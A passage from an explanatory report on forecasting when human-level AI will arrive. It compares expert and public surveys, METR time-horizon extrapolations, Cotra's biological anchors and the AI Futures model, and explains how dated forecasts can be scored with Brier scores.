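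These are good answers to criticism of the extinction questions, which drew most of the criticism, but they are less relevant to the dates. AI Impacts did find one bias in the dates, which makes the forecast slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general.

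The December 2024 survey has a more serious problem with its sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looks for names. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

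Another objection is that nobody, expert or not, has a sound basis for such forecasts. Grace mostly accepts this and says readers should treat the numbers as rough estimates. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who decides how strictly to regulate AI already relies on some view of the future, and the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess.

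### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

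The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for that chance. Newspapers could easily omit the condition and report that "experts expect AGI in 2050".

| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
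| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The 62.5% figure is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so if the conditional chance rises steadily between those years, the overall median is about 2057.

This is an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give chances of 95%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that it arrives by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives overall chances of 47.5%, 16% and 45%, with a median of 45%. The Institute could calculate the true figure from the individual answers.

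The same experts forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the chance of about 20% that the panel's answers imply for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because the 35% comes from means and the 20% from medians. If that doesn't explain all of it, many experts must think that AI could transform society before it meets the Institute's strict definition of AGI.

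The panel's opinion is moving slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered that question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by about 0.4 of a level and the experts' by 0.2. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8.

In 2025 the Institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the average expert's answer for this scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated the figure. The Institute corrected its wording after a reader objected.

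The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives the rapid scenario no chance, may still expect 23% of the panel to call progress rapid, because panellists will disagree about what they have seen. The panellists would also have to choose the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" in 2030 wouldn't mean that AI had cured any cancers.

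### Company heads, Metaculus and sceptics

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. When the Institute published its first results, it reported that they predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert on its panel expected much less progress. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports.

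Company heads rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts, so it is hard to tell when they have changed their minds. In January 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. Two months later CNBC reported him as saying five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. In 2026 he said that it "could arrive" by 2028. He may have changed his forecast twice, or he may have held the same broad probability curve throughout and described a different part of it each time.

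Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so its dates follow the news more closely than a survey's do. In 2020, its forecasters thought general AI was about 50 years away. By December 2024, their median date was 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. In July 2026, it was October 2032. The forecast moved decades earlier in four years and then stopped getting earlier, even though AI systems improved greatly in 2025 and 2026.

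Part of the reason may be that Metaculus's definition of general AI requires a system to assemble a model car as well as pass written tests, and better chatbots don't necessarily bring the car assembly any closer. The August 2028 date for weakly general AI depends on whether anyone bothers to run the old tests described in an earlier section.

The word "sceptic" covers people with very different forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, became known as a sceptic after telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That is still earlier than 2042, the forecast from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Some of those researchers are much more sceptical. In the 2023 survey, among those who supplied probabilities, the median chance of automating all occupations within 50 years was 10%, and at least 15% of them put the chance at zero.

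Of the 103 Cybernews respondents, 66% said that AGI exists or is at most five years away, 52.4% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 3.9% said that it was impossible. At least 18% of the sample must therefore hold both of the first two views, which means they either expect the breakthrough within five years or believe that it has already happened. The sample is too small to support much more than that.

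### What the public expects

Members of the public in the Institute's spring survey expected slower progress than the experts did. The Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Across the panel's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public thought 10%.

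The groups' near-term forecasts hardly differed. Each group forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes.

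The median member of the public expected AI's record to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but not eight hours until 2037. That would mean less than one and a half doublings in about ten years, when the record had just doubled in a few weeks. Most people have no reason to know how quickly such records rise, and by 2037 they may have meant little more than "not soon".

Other surveys have found much shorter public timelines. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked a representative sample of US adults about sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings. The median forecast was that it would arrive in five years, and one in five respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient.

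These answers are more consistent than they look. Someone who has had a convincing conversation with a chatbot may well think that AI will soon have feelings, but may doubt that the chatbot could do a full day's programming unsupervised. Whether the public expects advanced AI earlier or later than the experts do depends on which event is meant.

### Why the groups differ

The usual explanation for the different forecasts is that the groups define AGI differently. This explains some of the gap between company heads and everyone else, since a company head can choose a definition that the next model is likely to meet. It may also explain why the blogger at Astral Codex Ten, whose definition requires only that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives an earlier date for an even chance of AGI than AI Impacts' researchers or the Institute's experts. The blogger gives a 25% chance by 2027,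 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

However, definitions don't explain the gap between the two large groups of experts. HLMI requires machines to do every task, which Zvi calls "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey* because it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. HLMI must also cost less than human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI needs to do only non-physical work and may cost more, so in these respects it is easier to build and should arrive first. Yet the panel's overall median is about 2057, while the researchers' date for HLMI is 2042. The Institute's definition is stricter in other ways, since the AI must be on sale, surpass the 90th percentile of professionals and convince most of the panel, but these conditions are unlikely to add more than fifteen years.

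Selection probably matters more, since people who doubt that AGI is near rarely join the companies trying to build it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that AI would set off explosive growth. If this difference is typical, representing company researchers properly would make AI Impacts' date earlier.

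Company researchers also see new systems first. The interviews covered only 25 people and can't separate the effect of that knowledge from selection or loyalty to an employer. Knowledge of recent progress also can't fully explain the dates in the table. The Institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, although they answered 16 months after them, in spring 2026, and had much better AI systems to judge by.

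People most often distrust company heads' forecasts because of their incentives. Employees have incentives too, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her own statements because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which describes a recent series of video interviews. But a forecast can serve the forecaster's interests and still be right. Academics also have reputations to protect, and an early date that fails may embarrass them more than a late one. A later section scores the forecasts to find out whose to discount.

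Framing is the only explanation anyone has tested by experiment. In 2023, AI Impacts divided researchers at random, asking some to give years for set probabilities and others to give probabilities for set years. The first group's pooled forecast put an even chance of HLMI in 2040, and the second group's put it in 2057. This 17-year gap, between people from the same population answering about the same event, is larger than the gap between AI Impacts' researchers in 2024 and the Institute's experts in 2026. The Institute's question may have had a similar effect, since asking first about "before 2100" could make 2050 seem early, so its experts and AI Impacts' researchers may not disagree about AI at all.

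## Calculating a date from trends

Forecasters can calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose a quantity that grows as AI improves, measure how fast it has grown, decide what level would stand for the goal, and work out when the same growth would reach that level. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the formula is:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

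The last part of the formula is the number of doublings still to go. Growing from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a quantity that doubles every six months would take 18 months. The formula assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. The forecaster also has to choose the target, which no measurement can supply.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure forecasters use most is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

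METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which can be written as:

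chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024 (METR, 2026). Nobody knows which of these rates will hold for the next two years. The slowest is based on the longest period, while the fastest covers the methods companies use now but is based on only a few models.

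### From 16 hours to a working month

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 16 hours to 167 is about a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The horizon would reach the target in about January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in spring 2027 at four months per doubling (a common recent estimate), and in early 2028 at 196 days.

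The table repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's interval and for a target of a full working year.

| Target | Horizon in March 2026 | 89 days per doubling | Four months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 55 hours | August 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours | 16 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 167 hours | 8.5 hours | April 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
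| 2,000 hours | 55 hours | June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 16 hours | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2,000 hours | 8.5 hours | February 2028 | October 2028 | June 2030 |

An error in the starting level adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, but an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. METR's interval for the starting level is 2.7 doublings wide, which equals 11 months at four months per doubling, whatever the target. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days moves the date for a 167-hour target by one year and the date for a 2,000-hour target by two. The starting level therefore matters almost as much as the growth rate for a target near today's level, but less for a distant one.

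The choice of target has just as large an effect. Raising it from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the middle rate. More data would narrow the range of the other two inputs, but no data can show that a working month, or any other length, is equivalent to human-level AI. A system with a 167-hour horizon would complete about half of the month-long tasks in a suite made up mostly of software work, and that wouldn't satisfy any of the definitions of AGI described earlier.

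### Measuring at the top of the scale

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 its suite had few tasks that the best agents failed. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of the dates in the table have already passed, and the suite that METR used in March could not have shown whether they were right.

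METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new test suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

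The choice of tasks can change the trend even when the AI systems stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

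The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the normal spread between people would move them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

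Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024. Some of the fast growth in that period may come from the scale, so a trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 could be too steep for longer tasks.

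### Half the time, on tidy tasks

A model that succeeds 50% of the time is unreliable. An employer who gives it five jobs, each with an even chance of success, has a 3% chance of getting all five done properly. At 80% success, Mythos had a horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Fitting the curve above to the 50% and 80% horizons gives a k of about 0.85. If the curve holds for shorter tasks, the 99% horizon would be around four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure therefore only indicates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

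METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, requiring higher reliability only delays the milestone. The 80% horizon would need 5.7 doublings to grow from 3.1 hours to a working month of 167 hours. At four months per doubling, it would get there in February 2028, compared with spring 2027 for the 50% horizon.

The tasks are also unlike most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, agents don't have to deal with anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR had listed these differences itself. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two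 hours, since someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

AI's time horizon varies between fields more in length than in growth rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its software horizon and grows at the same rate, that occupation is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

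AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

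A rough calculation partly supports Naam. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Even the October figure is far below the 16 hours METR measured for Mythos, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. At that rate it would reach 167 hours in about May 2029, two years later than the calculation from METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's finding that it has grown slowly. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and extended to tasks much shorter than those in either group. OpenAI's researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve. So Naam has a strong case that METR's horizon is too high for ordinary research, but a weaker case that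 progress there is slow.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters had tried to solve the problem of choosing a target before METR's chart existed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a long draft report that used the brain as a guide. Its event was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the following steps:

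1. She estimated how much computing a human brain does, settling on about 10¹⁵ operations per second, with wide uncertainty.
2. From this and other biological comparisons, she made six estimates of the computing needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. These were her "anchors".
3. She forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would become cheaper, and how much more developers would be willing to spend.
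4. For each year, she worked out the chance that a developer could afford enough computing.

Cotra's lowest anchor was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds (about 32 years). Her highest was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, or about 10⁴¹ operations. These are 56 doublings apart, so if affordable computing, adjusted for better algorithms, doubled every year, the two anchors would give dates 56 years apart. Cotra gave weight to all six anchors and estimated that the chance of transformative AI would reach 50% around 2050.

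In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this kind of reasoning had never worked. He argued that a machine doesn't have to use computing the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses reveals little about how much an undiscovered algorithm will need. He pointed to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had compared computers with brains in the 1980s and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method could still set rough bounds on the date, even if it couldn't identify the year. This is a fair defence of a probability curve that spreads over many decades, but not of quoting "2050" alone.

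In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the remaining advances. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how she was extrapolating METR's chart by early 2026. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. Within a month METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model.

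### The AI Futures model

The formula uses a steady rate of AI progress, whether people or AI systems do the research. If AI systems do more of that research, progress should speed up. The AI Futures Project included this feedback in its model.

The model begins with forecasts of how much computing and how many researchers a leading company will have. It combines computing with better algorithms into one quantity called effective compute. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The original version then used METR's horizon to estimate how much effective compute it would take to build the Automated Coder, a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

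As effective compute grows, AI writes more of the code, so the company can run more experiments. Later, AI also gets better at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the modellers call research taste. Better experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Two things slow the cycle. Extra coders are little use when all the chips are busy, and good ideas become harder to find. The team runs the model many times with different settings to produce a probability curve.

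An invented example shows how much feedback can matter. Suppose the remaining research would take 24 months at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast throughout, the research takes about 14 months. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast for the first six months and 3 times as fast after that, the research takes less than 11 months.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. In spring 2025, the two versions of the model behind *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was then 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model and METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. By November he had moved it to 2035, based on early results from a new model that the team released at the end of the year. The team said the later dates came mostly from expecting less help from AI before it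 automates coding completely, which weakens the early part of the feedback.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that they had switched to METR's enlarged task suite, so part of the change came from measuring mostly the same AI systems with different tasks.

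According to Longterm Wiki, the team changed the default settings on the model's public website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. The equations are the same with either set, but the date they produce depends on whose judgements are used as inputs.

### Curves that steepen

The most disputed question about the model is whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before, which would make the curve superexponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 2,000 hours in 21 months. The same growth takes 28 months at a steady rate, and 38 months if each doubling takes 10% longer. Reaching the 167-hour target takes 12 months with shortening doublings, 13.5 at a steady rate and 15 with lengthening ones, so the dispute affects distant dates much more than near ones.

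Critics object that choosing such a curve assumes the conclusion. In the example, the ever-shorter doublings add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. The date would be the same if today's horizon were one second, because the 40 months depend only on the length of the first doubling and how fast the doublings shrink. METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

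The modellers reply that an infinite horizon isn't absurd, because an AI system with finite abilities would have one if it could do every task people can do, however long. They also argue that longer tasks may need few new skills, since someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show when the steepening will start or how quickly it will happen, and the date depends on both.

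METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much a forecast date depends on a model's assumptions. The AI Futures model has 33 adjustable parameters, and changing the one that controls how the time-horizon trend steepens could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't rely on the time horizon in this way. It still includes AI's contribution to research, and it predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but it can also leave out something important.

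By August 2026 the AI Futures team had accepted much of this criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names two "huge weaknesses" in the original method: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, if any finite horizon does, and people disagree about the steepening. The team added two other ways to set the target, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It prefers the uplift method, which estimates how long "uplift minus one" takes to double and extends that trend. Suppose engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the target is ten times as fast. Uplift minus one has to rise from 0.5 to 9, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 25 months if each takes six. This method avoids the argument about horizons, but forecasters still have to choose the target uplift.

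### Chips, electricity and money

A trend can also end because what drives it runs out. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of computing are informative because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investors' bets. The same economics also limits how long spending can keep growing quickly. If companies spent 1% of a country's output on AI computing and doubled their spending every year, they would need the country's whole output in under seven years. Power stations and grid connections also take years to build, so companies can't always buy more computing quickly, even if they have the money. If spending slows, progress will depend more on better algorithms.

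Growth may slow much sooner because of a limit on how fast companies can expand reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Companies have greatly increased their use of it since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of all computing. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% multiplies its computing for reinforcement learning by 50, but after that, this computing can grow only about as fast as the company's total. This argument favours a doubling time closer to 196 days than to 89.

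The most recent evidence doesn't show the slowdown yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers who examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months. But the researchers changed their minds several times during the work and weren't confident of this conclusion. That period would include five of the seven 167-hour dates in the table that are still to come, but at most one of the three 2,000-hour dates calculated from a 16-hour start.

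### The revision of November 2026

The same investigation prompted the AI Futures team's largest change. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the figure was 1.9. METR was sure that faster growth in computing hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%, AI's help was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

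Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the team's model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The update notes that such a speed-up requires far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on how many experiments the chips can run.

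The team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

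In one method, the team kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This date is hard to rely on because those runs were extreme results from a model that had just produced a large error. The team also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July and December 2027. An extrapolation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The dates are similar, but several of these methods use evidence from the same company, so they could all be wrong together.

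Outsiders can't check the most important part of that evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". METR says that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also says that further automation could speed up progress again. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that many people who changed their forecasts in November had been ignoring what the companies were already reporting.

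METR's range alone is wide enough to be consistent with these different views. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at either end of the range, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. Research that would take 24 months at the old pace would then take 9 to 19 months, not counting any further feedback.

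## Scoring dated forecasts

Once the date in a forecast has passed, anyone can compare the probability with what happened. For a yes-or-no question, scorers write down 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it didn't. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and this result:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
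|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. It also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she expects 0.30, and if she retreats to 50% she gets 0.25. In general, someone who believes q but says p expects a score of:

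q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term before the plus sign comes from the uncertainty of the event, which she can't change. The rest is zero only if she gives the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". If scorers used the plain difference instead of its square, she would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. The researcher at Open Philanthropy found that some studies of long-range forecasting had used rules that didn't reliably reward honest probabilities.

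### What a good score looks like

The organisers of the forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives scores that, when halved, are about 0.27 for giving every outcome equal odds and 0.07 for the best forecaster of the second year. On the halved scale, someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16, which was roughly the middle of the field. About 70% of superforecasters remained superforecasters the next year, so their scores weren't mainly luck.

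Luck matters a great deal when there are only a few questions, though. If independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, a good forecaster says 80% for each, and a worse one might say 60%. The worse forecaster has a 20% chance of having the better score after one event, and still has a 12% chance after ten events and a 6% chance after 30.

Scores on different questions also can't be compared directly. Suppose someone says every January that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving that year, and it arrives in the thirtieth year. She never gave a useful warning, but her average score is 0.033, less than half that of the tournament's best forecaster, because nearly all her questions were easy. The tournament's organisers avoided this by choosing questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

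### Forecasts that are still open

A dated forecast can count against a forecaster before AGI arrives. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If the year ends without AGI, the first person had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second had given it 95%. A reader should then multiply their trust in the first forecaster, relative to the second, by 50/95, or about 0.53. If the reader had trusted them equally, the new weights would be about 34% and 66%.

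The table extends the same invented forecasts by three years.

| End of year | Early forecaster's chance of AGI by then | Late forecaster's chance | Early forecaster's standing if AGI hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 5% | 0.53 |
| 2028 | 70% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 2029 | 80% | 15% | 0.24 |
| 2030 | 85% | 20% | 0.19 |

By the end of 2028 the early forecaster trails by three to one. But he gave 2029 a 10% chance and his rival gave it 5%, so if AGI arrives that year, he finishes ahead by two to one, even though his median was off by two years. At the end of 2028 it would be reasonable, on the evidence so far, to judge his rival the better forecaster, but that judgment would turn out wrong a year later.

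### Simon, Minsky and 95 predictions

The best-known failed forecasts are from the 1960s. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". His deadline was between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, depending on the length of a generation.

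A third prediction, which *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, was that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. He had given a timescale of a whole generation in his own book three years earlier, which is some reason to believe him, so the book is a better source for critics to cite.

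Neither man gave a probability. Simon's Brier score would be 0.90 if he was 95% sure, but 0.36 if he was 60% sure. People also remember these predictions because they failed so badly, and two famous failures don't show how accurate researchers' forecasts were in general.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), the source of the 95 predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite. They started with 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s, and could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. Experts disagreed widely about how far away it was, and their predictions followed much the same pattern as those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, the most common range.

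This is good evidence that being an expert didn't help much. It is weaker evidence that AI is "always twenty years away", since well over half the predictions fell outside the range. The sample includes only published predictions that someone later found, and people who think AI is 150 years away have less reason to publish a prediction. Many of the newer predictions also hadn't reached their target dates by 2012. They resembled the failed predictions only in their time horizons, and a twenty-year forecast made in 2010 may rest on much better evidence than one made in 1965.

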